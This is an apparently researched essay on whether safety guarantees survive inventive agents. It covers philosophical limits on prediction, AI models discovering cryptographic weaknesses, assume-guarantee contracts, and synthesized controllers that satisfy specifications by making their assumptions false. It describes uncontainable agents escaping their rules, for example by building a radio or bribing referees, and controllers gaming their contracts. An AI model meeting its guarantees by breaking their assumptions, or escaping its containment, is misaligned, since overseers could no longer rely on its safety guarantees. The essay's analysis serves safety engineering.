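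Popper's argument also allows partial predictions. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build it. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that shortages and price controls will produce a black market if nobody punishes the traders. A safety guarantee is also a conditional prediction, so his argument does not rule it out, but it does bear on whether we can predict that the guarantee's conditions will stay true.

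Applied to an AI agent, Popper's argument would be that whether a shielding condition stays true depends on what the agent discovers, and its developers can't predict its discoveries, so they can't predict whether the condition will hold. The first premise is false for some conditions and some agents. For example, a vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed program discovers nothing. The second premise is less secure than Popper's, because he was thinking of a society that tries to predict itself, whereas developers with a fast enough machine could in principle run a copy of a slower agent and see what it finds. But developers often want an agent because it can find things that they can't.

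Popper made a related argument about eclipses, which astronomers can predict far in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought such forecasts combine conditional laws with the fact that the laws' conditions hold. He claimed this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space separates it from other systems, but modern society does not.

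Isolation is a shielding condition, and it seems to matter more than recurrence. Astronomers can predict the path of a comet that will pass the sun once and never return, if nothing else pulls on it. But isolation cannot protect a system from discoveries made inside it. A wall around the house would not keep a proof's conclusion about the indoor temperature true if the household robot thought of a new way to cool the rooms.

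### The wheel and the agent who defies predictions

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applies a version of Popper's argument to concepts. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first speaker has to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires the concept.

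The argument works best when the idea is the hard part of an invention. It is weaker for something like a fusion power station, which engineers could describe long before anyone could build one. A vaguer forecast can also avoid the problem. The Stone Age speaker could have predicted "an easier way to move heavy loads" without having the idea of a wheel. Similarly, a safety engineer can predict that the robot may find a new way to cool the house. The engineer then has a reason to distrust the proof about the temperature, but still doesn't know what to guard.

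Michael Scriven's argument, from a 1965 essay, does not require the agent to have new ideas. He imagines a person who wants to defy predictions and has to choose between two options. If the predictor announces one option, the person picks the other. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the person has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor, because the person can then work out the prediction and do the opposite.

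David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had not shown that both sides could have enough time to finish their calculations. To predict the person's choice, the predictor has to work through all of the person's reasoning, including the person's attempt to work out the prediction. The person has to do the same with the predictor's reasoning. Each calculation would then contain all of the other plus some extra steps, so each would have to take longer than the other. That is impossible, so at least one side will not finish. An agent that wants to defy a verifier is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, though the reply doesn't show that the verifier would win either. The result may depend on which of them has more computing power and more information about the other.

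Even a perfectly defiant person has only two options, so an observer can predict that the person will take one of them. If both options are harmless, nobody needs to know which one the person will choose.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described a different obstacle to prediction, which exists even when the agent isn't trying to defy the prediction. He named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself.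 Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's exact moves while still predicting that it will reach its goal.

Uncertainty about an inventive agent's moves differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose a chess game depends on three positions, each with 20 legal moves, and in each position only one move keeps the win. An observer who can't tell which move that is might give each a probability of 5%. "RandomBlue" is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so the observer has the same expectations about its next move as about Deep Blue's. But RandomBlue will find all three winning moves in an average of one game in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), while Deep Blue may find them nearly every time.

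A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue probably means that the observer has missed something. An engineer who assigned well-calibrated probabilities to each of an agent's steps, and then treated the steps as independent, would be forecasting Deep Blue as if it were RandomBlue. If three steps all had to go right to break a shielding condition, the engineer would judge that sequence very unlikely, even if the agent could reliably find it.

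Not knowing an agent's goal is a separate problem from not knowing its moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal exactly but could not predict its moves. Conversely, an observer may know every option a driver has at a junction but have no idea where the driver is going. Arbital adds that people could recognize good engineering in an alien machine, such as superconducting cables for carrying power, without knowing what the machine was for. So learning exactly what an agent wanted would help developers predict results, but they might still be unable to list its methods. They could be confident that the household robot will clear the smoke without knowing whether it will use the windows.

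Testers can run an agent in a simulation before releasing it, but to find out what it would do in the world, they have to give it the inputs that the world would give it. For that they need the same model of the world whose accuracy is in doubt. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that somebody could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations by hand. This is correct in principle, but those calculations require only the chess position as input.

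Vingean uncertainty disappears in simple, closed settings. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no intelligence could surprise a good player by winning. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that this holds only while the agent has to play by the rules. An agent that could turn its circuits into a radio might contact the outside world and pay a stranger to attack its opponent. Another essay in the series, *real is rich*, lists ways to win a real chess game, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces when nobody is looking, and this list has no natural end.

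Some methods might be unrecognizable even to someone who saw them in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone in the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but if they saw the plans of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. The essay also gives an opposite case, in which chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident, without listing every possible recipe, that nobody, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals.

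Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and argues that if humans can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. This is too strong when the effects are narrow enough, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. A mediocre chess player can confirm a checkmate that only a master would have found. Similarly, the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check some complete attacks on codes by running them. But for a safety guarantee, people have to check that a plan has no harmful effects as well as that it reaches its goal. Ruling out harmful effects is much harder when the plan's effects pass through people and institutions that no one fully understands.

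### Discoveries that remove an assumption

Proofs in cryptography often depend openly on a hardness assumption, which is the claim that a problem has no fast solution. Cryptographers build codes on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover the primes from a large enough product in a practical time.

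A typical security proof shows that if some attacker can break the code in a given time with a given probability, then some algorithm can solve a problem assumed to be hard in not much more time and with not much less probability. So if no fast algorithm solves the problem, no fast attack breaks the code. The proof covers every attack without listing any, but it relies on the assumption that no algorithm solves the problem quickly, including algorithms nobody has thought of. The main evidence for that assumption is that many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm.

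SIKE shows how quickly this evidence can become obsolete. It was a method for agreeing on secret keys that cryptographers hoped would resist future quantum computers. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept it as a candidate for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in about an hour, on a single core of an ordinary processor. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the design on which SIKE was based, but which the designers had not connected to their problem. The proof that SIKE is secure if its problem is hard contained no error, but the problem turned out not to be hard.

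AI systems now make discoveries of this kind too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also improved attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

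On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics. They withheld their methods but moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

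According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed". No model made a true mathematical claim false. But the security of messages in practice depends on no attacker knowing a fast method, and that condition can stop holding from one day to the next. An agent that can discover such a method can interfere with any guarantee that relies on this condition, unless the model behind the guarantee allows for the discovery. Unlike opening a window, making the discovery does not require the agent to touch the system it affects.

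Restricting one agent may not preserve a hardness assumption, because anyone in the world who can do the mathematics could undermine it. A robot, by contrast, has to reach a house's windows to break them. The two companies found weaknesses separately, and they warn in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

Cryptographers can prepare for a failure without predicting which problem will turn out to be easy, and Popper's argument allows this kind of partial prediction. In 2025, for example, NIST chose a backup encryption method based on different mathematics from its main one. A system that correctly combines two such methods stays secure if the mathematical assumption behind either one holds. As with duplicate temperature sensors, though, the benefit is smaller if one cause can make both fail. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), says that unless AI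 undermines all of the hard problems, this is an ideal time for it to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements for the old ones.

### Proofs that cover every move

Nobody can list an inventive agent's methods in advance, but a proof may not need the list. For example, we can prove that a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, in any game and however skilled the player. Suppose we number the chessboard's columns and rows from 1 to 8 and add the two numbers for the bishop's square. The sum is odd on every light square and even on every dark one. Each diagonal step changes both numbers by 1, so the sum changes by 2, 0 or −2, and an odd sum stays odd.

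Yudkowsky himself recommends this kind of reasoning. In Arbital's essay on Vinge's principle, an agent has to decide whether to build a more capable successor. It can't know the successor's particular actions, so it should refer to them only "inside quantifiers", meaning in claims about all of the successor's actions or about some action of a given kind. A guarantee is therefore compatible with Vingean uncertainty as long as it doesn't depend on predicting particular moves.

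The same method works for hedges. The hedge "The robot does not open a window, remove insulation or break a wall" lists causes, and the list is unfinished. An engineer can replace it with "The house never loses more than 0.1 kilowatts per degree", which limits the effect whatever the cause, and so rules out even methods of cooling that nobody has invented. Together with a working heater and a limit on how cold it gets outside, this condition is enough to prove that the house stays warm. The engineer then has one quantity to protect and doesn't need to foresee every method, but somebody still has to establish that the condition will hold with the robot in the house.

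In cryptography, the security proof for the one-time pad needs no hardness assumption. Suppose a general wants to send 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait". The general first flips a coin that only the general and the recipient can see, and sends the other digit if it lands heads. An enemy who thought there was a 30% chance of an attack now intercepts a 1. This happens if the message was "attack" and the coin landed tails, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or if the message was "wait" and the coin landed heads, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance of an attack, given the 1, is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35), which is still 30%, so the enemy has learned nothing about the message.

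Longer messages need a new coin flip for every digit, and the record of the flips is the key. Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that this gives perfect secrecy. Even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of future mathematics, an opponent would learn nothing about the message from the intercepted digits except its length. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could not find a mathematical weakness here, because the proof rules one out.

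However, the proof assumes that the key is random, stays secret and is never reused. In the 1940s, the makers of Soviet one-time pads printed some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages. This did not contradict the theorem, which applies only to keys used once. The secrecy assumption is even broader, since the coin must be hidden from every camera, every new kind of sensor and everyone who might persuade the recipient to reveal how it landed.

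An inventive agent can therefore still find a method that nobody foresaw, but it has to use that method against the key instead of the message. This can be a great improvement, because guarding one key is easier than anticipating all future mathematics, but how great depends on what the agent can reach and what it might discover. Some have proposed limiting guarantees to agents that cannot discover new physics. That would make it easier to trust the locks and walls around the key, but it would not make it easier to trust the person who carries it.

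## Stating assumptions in assume-guarantee contracts

To guarantee that the house stays warm, someone has to ensure it never loses more than 0.1 kilowatts per degree. Engineers who build a machine from many suppliers' parts face the same problem with every part. For each one, they write an assume-guarantee contract, which states the conditions the part needs from its surroundings and what it will do if those conditions are met.

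The idea grew out of work on programs that run at the same time. A proof about a program that runs alone assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones pointed out that this assumption is usually hidden and that the operating system is responsible for keeping it true. The assumption fails when programs deliberately share a variable. Jones therefore gave each program a rely-condition, which limits the changes that other programs may make, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes that it may make itself.

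In one of Jones's examples, several tasks search parts of a list for the earliest entry with some property. They share a variable *t*, which records the earliest position found so far. Each task has a rely-condition that the list stays the same and *t* never increases. It guarantees to change *t* only by lowering it to the position of an entry with the property. The tasks can run together because each one's guarantee implies the others' rely-conditions. If something else breaks a task's rely-condition, the contract allows that task to do anything.

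*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) used a pair of statements for each process in a network that communicates by messages. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) extended the approach to timing, faults and physical motion. By then, car and aircraft makers had begun to buy whole subsystems from suppliers, and they found some errors only when they put the parts together.

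### A contract for brakes

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of runs, where a run is a complete history of a component and its surroundings. The assumption *A* contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as the component needs. The guarantee *G* contains the runs in which the component does its job. If *M* is the set of runs that the component can produce, it satisfies the contract when

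*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

For example, a car that brakes from speed *v* with a steady deceleration *a* stops in *v*²/(2*a*) meters. Suppose a contract for a car traveling at 20 m/s assumes that the car and the road allow a deceleration of at least 6 m/s², and guarantees that the car will stop within 34 meters. A car that brakes as hard as it can will meet this contract, because 20²/(2 × 6) is about 33.

On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the same car needs 100 meters to stop. It still satisfies the contract, because the run lies outside *A*, and it would do so even if it did not brake. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives the general rule that a contract guarantees nothing in a state that its assumption excludes.

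A more useful contract would assume only 2 m/s² and guarantee that the car stops within 200/*a* meters, where *a* is the deceleration available. This gives 100 meters on the ice and still gives 33 on the dry road. It refines the original contract, which means that it assumes less and promises more. In symbols, (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) if

*A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

This formula and the next one count every run outside a contract's assumption as part of its guarantee. This does not change which components satisfy the contract. A carmaker can swap in a part that satisfies a refined contract without rechecking the rest of the car. But even the refined contract guarantees nothing on a surface that allows only 1 m/s².

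### Giving the duty to another component

Suppose the carmaker wants the car to stop within 34 meters wherever it drives, and adds a route planner to keep it off slippery roads. The planner's contract assumes that road reports are correct, and guarantees that the car uses only roads where it can brake at 6 m/s² or more, which is the condition the brakes' contract assumes.

Composition is the operation that combines two contracts into one for the whole system. Benveniste and colleagues define it as

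*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂,

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂),

where ¬ means "all runs not in". The obvious choice for *A* would be *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, which requires the surroundings to meet both assumptions. The extra term removes demands that one component already meets for the other. Take any run in which the road reports are correct. If the road has enough grip, both assumptions hold and the run is in *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. If it doesn't, the planner has broken its guarantee, so the run is in ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂). *A* therefore contains every run with correct reports, and the car's owner no longer has to assume anything about ice.

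The owner now depends on the reports, which is an improvement only if the reports are more reliable than the weather. For larger systems, software can track such dependencies. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), for instance, deals with automatically computing compositions of contracts written in a logic of events over time.

### Circular assumptions

The brakes rely on the planner, but not the other way around. When two components rely on each other, their contracts may not be enough to show that either will do its job. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) describes two processes whose outputs both start at 0. Each process repeatedly copies the other's output. Each can guarantee that its output is always 0 if the other's always is, and both outputs do stay at 0. Each can also guarantee that its output will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. Both processes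 meet this guarantee too, but neither output ever becomes 1.

For either pair of contracts, the composition formula guarantees only that both outputs behave as described or neither does. An argument about time rules out "neither" in the "always 0" case, since the first process to change its output would violate its guarantee while the other still satisfied its own. In the "eventually 1" case, neither process can be the first to violate its guarantee, because a process that never outputs 1 does not violate it at any particular moment.

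Jonsson and Tsay explain Misra and Chandy's solution in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*. A component must keep its guarantee up to the present step if its surroundings have met the assumption up to the previous step. Both guarantees then hold at the start, and if they have held so far, they hold for one more step, so they hold forever. This works for safety properties, which can fail only at a definite moment.

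The step-by-step version also matters when an agent can predict that an assumption will fail. Suppose the brake contract covers a whole trip and assumes good grip throughout. If the contract only means "if *A*, then *G*", a car that will meet ice in the last kilometer has no obligation to brake properly on the dry roads before it. Under the step-by-step version, the car must brake properly until it reaches the ice. Abadi and Lamport thought that the two versions allow the same systems in practice, because a system could exploit the difference only by predicting that its surroundings would break the assumption. A capable agent may be able to make that prediction, and if it can break the assumption itself, it can exploit the difference without predicting what its surroundings will do.

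### Computing a missing assumption

Sometimes designers know what they want a component to do but not what they have to assume. If the car must stop within 40 meters from 20 m/s, they can solve 400/(2*a*) = 40 and find that a deceleration of 5 m/s² is enough. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a method for systems that react to a stream of events. Their example, simplified from a real hardware design, is a device that receives the signals "request" and "cancel" and sends the signal "grant". It has to follow two rules:

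- after every request, it sends a grant at some later step;
- if there is a cancel or a grant at one step, it sends no grant at the next.

No device can follow both rules in all circumstances, because a cancel at every step would forbid every grant. Assuming that no cancel ever arrives makes the task solvable, but that assumption is much too strong. A device built on it could ignore the cancel signal, and its contract would be useless to anyone who needed to cancel.

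It is enough to assume that after every request there is some later step without a cancel. The device can then send its grant at the step after that one, if it hasn't already done so. The assumption would be too weak if the cancel-free step could be the step of the request itself. A request could then arrive without a cancel, and the device could grant it at the next step. If a second request arrives during that step, also without a cancel, and a cancel arrives at every step after that, the device can never grant the second request. It can't do so at the following step because it has just sent a grant, and after that the cancels prevent it. If the device had waited before granting the first request, cancels might have started immediately and blocked that grant.

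The required assumption can be weakened further, for example by allowing endless cancels once the device has granted the request. Sometimes there is no single weakest assumption. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues treats the problem as a game between the device and its surroundings. It first forbids as few of the surroundings' moves as possible, then requires the surroundings to keep making certain other moves as long as they keep getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of these required moves is computationally hard, so the algorithm looks for a set from which it can't remove any.

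Chatterjee and colleagues also require that the surroundings be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the device does. Otherwise designers could "solve" a hard task by assuming that their own device behaves conveniently. However, the algorithm works only with the signals in the specification, so it can identify endless cancels as a problem but not the device's need for electricity.

### Who can make an assumption false

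Nature, other people or the contracted system itself may be able to make an assumption false. For example, a car's available deceleration can fall because of freezing rain, because a garage fitted worn tires, or because the car braked so often that its brakes overheated.

Designers can use weather records to estimate how often rain will freeze. They can give the garage a contract of its own and inspect its work, or use an adversary model if they expect sabotage. If the car can break the assumption, it makes more sense to make the assumption part of the car's guarantee, such as a promise to keep the brakes cool enough. Another component can take on the duty instead, as long as the car cannot interfere with that component.

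Benveniste and colleagues build part of this distinction into their theory by separating the variables a component controls from those it does not. They call a contract compatible only if its assumption allows every sequence of values the component could give the variables it controls. The assumption "no window opens" fails this test if the household robot's contract lists the windows among the variables it controls. But if the designers list the rate of heat loss as outside the robot's control, "the house loses at most 0.1 kilowatts per degree" passes, even if the real robot can reach the windows. The robot is then an interferer that the test fails to detect because the designers' list was wrong.

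The list can also go out of date. Benveniste and colleagues note that contracts that are each compatible on their own may become incompatible when combined, because one component may control variables that the other only makes assumptions about. Something similar happens if someone gives the robot an email account. The robot can then ask a resident to open a window, so an assumption about the residents becomes partly an assumption about the robot. Designers therefore need to sort the assumptions again whenever an agent gets a new tool or becomes more persuasive.

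### What a written assumption achieves

If the car takes 50 meters to stop, investigators who know the contracts can measure how much deceleration the road allowed. If it allowed 6 m/s², the brakes failed to meet their contract. If it allowed less, either the planner failed or the reports were wrong. Before the car goes on sale, an inspector can ask whether 6 m/s² is realistic. While the car drives, a program can check whether the road allows that much deceleration.

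Contracts can also expose an assumption that no component guarantees. In the case of the Wi-Fi flaw, composing the encryption and handshake proofs as contracts would have left the assumption about the counter in the result.

However, a contract can't reveal an assumption that nobody thought to write down. If the car is traveling at 25 m/s but its speedometer reads 20, it needs 52 meters to stop on a road that allows a deceleration of 6 m/s². The brake contract's assumption about deceleration covers any cause of weak braking, but the contract doesn't include an assumption that the speedometer is accurate.

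### Contracts for AI systems

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of contracts for AI agents, in which each software layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In their example, a robot in a care setting has to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. One layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules. Another checks that the robot is in conditions its designers have certified it for, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third controls its movements.

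These guarantees are probabilities. If each layer works in 99% of the cases in which the layers before it worked, all three work in about 97% (0.99³). Bensalem and colleagues say that the later guarantees don't apply outside the certified conditions, and they list drift in those conditions as an open problem. The robot's own behavior could cause such drift, as when the planner led a robot across wet floors.

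Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, attaches a record of the test conditions to each safety result, so that software can combine results as developers assemble a system. This is similar to a contract, but the rules for combining results also need proofs. In one example, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for a system in which they vote. If each score is the proportion of images the model still classifies correctly under attack, both models might be right on only 40% of the images. A system that failed whenever they disagreed would then score 0.4.

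How firmly a program enforces a condition matters most when the AI model could break it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studies programs that call on a language model and distinguishes three levels of enforcement. At the weakest level, the program only states the condition in the prompt. At the middle level, it checks the model's answer and rejects or repairs a bad one. At the strongest level, the model lacks the means to break the condition, for example because the program never gives it the tool it would need.

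*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to an agent's use of tools. One contract assumes that a company's policy service supplies valid authorizations, and guarantees that the agent gives refunds only within the authorized limit. The paper's program, ContrAgent, distinguishes a failure of the service from a violation by the agent. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with other methods, including the use of another AI model as a judge, and its runtime checks were far faster.

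ContrAgent can block a tool call before it happens or score a finished session. If an agent tries to give an excessive refund and the policy service fails later in the session, the live check would block the refund, but the score for the finished session would count only the failed assumption and record no violation of that contract by the agent. Anyone using these scores to judge an agent should also check what it did before the assumption failed.

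## How a system can meet its contract by breaking the assumption

A football coach promises the club's owners that the team will win a match, provided that none of the players gets injured. If the team is losing near the end, the coach can still keep the promise by injuring a player. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, use this example to criticize contracts that say only "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". Like the car on ice, the coach meets such a contract whenever its assumption is false, so only one of the four possible outcomes breaks it:

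| | Assumption false | Assumption true |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee false | Contract met | Contract broken |
| Guarantee true | Contract met | Contract met |

Assumption falsification means meeting a contract by making its assumption false. Some programs compute controllers directly from contracts, and these controllers often falsify the assumption.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a precise statement of how it should respond to events. The synthesis program treats the task as an endless game between the environment and the system. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and then the system chooses the outputs, such as motor commands. The system wins a run if "assumptions imply guarantees" is true of that run. The program looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, and that strategy becomes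 the controller. If there is no such strategy, the contract is unrealizable.

Engineers often write these contracts in linear temporal logic, a language for describing events over time. Synthesis from the full language can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the contract, so many use a restricted class called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) contract contains three kinds of condition, and each can be an assumption about the environment or a guarantee by the system:

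- initial conditions, which say how a run may start;
- safety conditions, which limit the moves that a player may make at each step;
- liveness conditions, which require something to happen again and again, forever.

The initial and safety conditions become the rules of the game. Let GF *p* mean that *p* is true infinitely often. If the liveness assumptions are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and the liveness guarantees are *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, the system wins a run in which both players follow the rules if

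(GF *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *a*ₘ) ⇒ (GF *g*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *g*ₙ).

The standard algorithm solves this game in time at most proportional to *m* × *n* × *N*², where *N* is the number of states. A model with *k* yes-or-no variables has 2ᵏ states, so the time is still exponential in *k*, but much less than doubly exponential.

### Robots that park

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots, A and B, in a maze of six cells. The program has to compute a controller for A, which must keep visiting two of the corners while B keeps visiting the other two.

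| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A's corner | passage | B's corner |
| Lower row | B's corner (B starts here) | passage | A's corner (A starts here) |

Walls on the left and right separate the two rows, so a robot can change rows only through the passage in the middle. In each round, B and then A can move by at most one cell, and they can't share a cell. If B could stay in the passage forever, no controller for A would succeed, so the contract assumes that B visits both of its own corners infinitely often.

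In the intended strategy, A waits in the lower right corner until B has gone through to the upper row. A then enters the passage, waits for B to reach the upper right corner, and goes on to the upper left. It returns in the same way.

When Majumdar and colleagues gave this contract to the synthesis program slugs, it produced a different strategy. Once B has gone up, A moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever. B can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and A wins without ever reaching the upper left. If B doesn't set off immediately, A parks in the passage instead.

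The algorithm ranks states by how they lead to a win. In another small game, Majumdar and colleagues show that it gives the same rank to a state from which the system can reach its goal and to one from which the system can only keep the assumption false. The ranking favors neither blocking nor reaching the goal, although a designer would want the system to reach the goal.

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that patrols between two places on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, which may be a human. The contract assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away if the two have been next to each other for a long time. It also forbids the obstacle to move toward the robot when they are adjacent. When the obstacle is in a corner, the computed controller often makes the robot pin it there instead of going to its goal.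 The obstacle then cannot move away, which breaks the assumption and releases the robot from its duty to patrol.

A real robot has shown similar behavior. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) assumed that the forklift's station sensor would not change while it stood still, and that driving forward would eventually take it away from a station. Their forklift sometimes stopped and never moved again. They traced the cause by labeling each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it. If the forklift drove forward and was still at the station one step later, it stopped for good, so the second assumption could never come true. This controller had 80 states, but later versions had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

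### Refusing every grant

Bloem and colleagues give an even simpler example, a device that receives requests and sends grants. The contract assumes that requests keep arriving forever, and that after each request, no other arrives until the device has sent a grant. The guarantee is that the device sends a grant one step after every request. The device can meet this contract by never sending a grant, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests, which breaks the first assumption, or make another one too early, which breaks the second.

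GR(1) programs usually exclude this strategy by using a stricter interpretation of the contract, in which the system may not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This is similar to the step-by-step version of contracts described earlier. The device breaks its guarantee as soon as one grant is late, possibly while the environment is still keeping every rule. But if the device guarantees only that every request will eventually get a grant, it has not definitely broken its promise at any moment, so refusing every grant wins again. Parking works in the maze for the same reason, because A has no deadline for reaching its corners.

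Deadlines may not help. Suppose B must visit each of its corners at least every 20 rounds and A must visit each of its own at least every 50. A can stay in the passage until B misses its deadline, and after that A has no obligations. A's deadline has to be fairly long because A needs time to wait for B, but that gives A enough time to make B fail first.

When an assumption is false, a controller can be released even from guarantees that have little to do with that assumption. Maoz and Ringert assumed that their forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. Unstable readings from a distance sensor made it seem that there were more, and the forklift then kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes that stops serving any of them when the 100th arrives.

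### Testing a contract with an impossible guarantee

An engineer who notices a loophole can add an exception. Ehlers and colleagues describe a contract that assumes a door opens again and again, but never while the robot is standing just inside it. The robot can break this assumption by standing there forever, which keeps the door shut. The engineer can fix this by changing the assumption to let the door stay closed while the robot is there. But Ehlers and colleagues point out that such loopholes can be numerous and hard to find, and that finding them all by hand would defeat the purpose of automatic synthesis.

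In 2010, Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli suggested a way to check whether a system can meet its contract by breaking the assumptions. They call an environment well-separated from the system if the system cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. To test this, a program keeps the assumptions, removes the system's rules, and replaces the system's goal with an impossible one. The system can then meet the contract only by making an assumption false. If it has a strategy for doing so from at least one state that can be reached under the environment's rules, the environment is not well-separated.

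The maze fails this test because A can park in the passage. Engineers can run the test with the ordinary synthesis algorithm. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) applied such an analysis to 79 contracts and found that the problem was common. It also shows how to find a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem, so an engineer knows which ones to rewrite.

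### Keeping the assumption within reach

Failing the test doesn't mean that every controller for the contract will block the environment. The intended strategy for the maze is a good one, and the synthesis program only needs a reason to choose it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. If *L*(*f*) is the set of runs that are possible when the system follows strategy *f*, *L*(*A*) is the set of runs that satisfy the assumptions, and pfx gives all the finite beginnings of a set of runs, the requirement is

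pfx(*L*(*f*)) = pfx(*L*(*f*) ∩ *L*(*A*)).

A strategy that parks A fails as soon as A parks, because B can then never visit both corners again. If a strategy passes and also wins the original game, an environment that meets its assumptions whenever it can will meet them, and the system will meet its guarantees too.

Nobody can check non-conflictingness by looking at one run at a time. Suppose one version of A follows the intended strategy, and another waits for B to leave and then occupies B's corner for good. If B never moves, both versions produce the same run, in which the two robots stand still forever. Yet B could have met the assumption by setting off at any moment with the first version, and had no way to meet it with the second. The versions differ in what would have happened if B had moved, so no condition on single runs can separate them. The engineer therefore can't add non-conflictingness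 to the contract as another GR(1) guarantee.

It needs a new algorithm, but not a much slower one. The standard algorithm nests three calculations, each of which grows or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing, and the new one nests four. With *d* levels of nesting, the running time is at most proportional to *N* raised to a power, which is *d*/2 rounded up. That power is 2 for both algorithms, so both have a bound of *N*².

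The requirement is weak because one possible continuation is enough to satisfy it. A strategy in which A leaves the passage only after B makes a long and peculiar sequence of moves would still be non-conflicting. If B represents a person who is unlikely ever to make those moves, the assumption would almost certainly fail.

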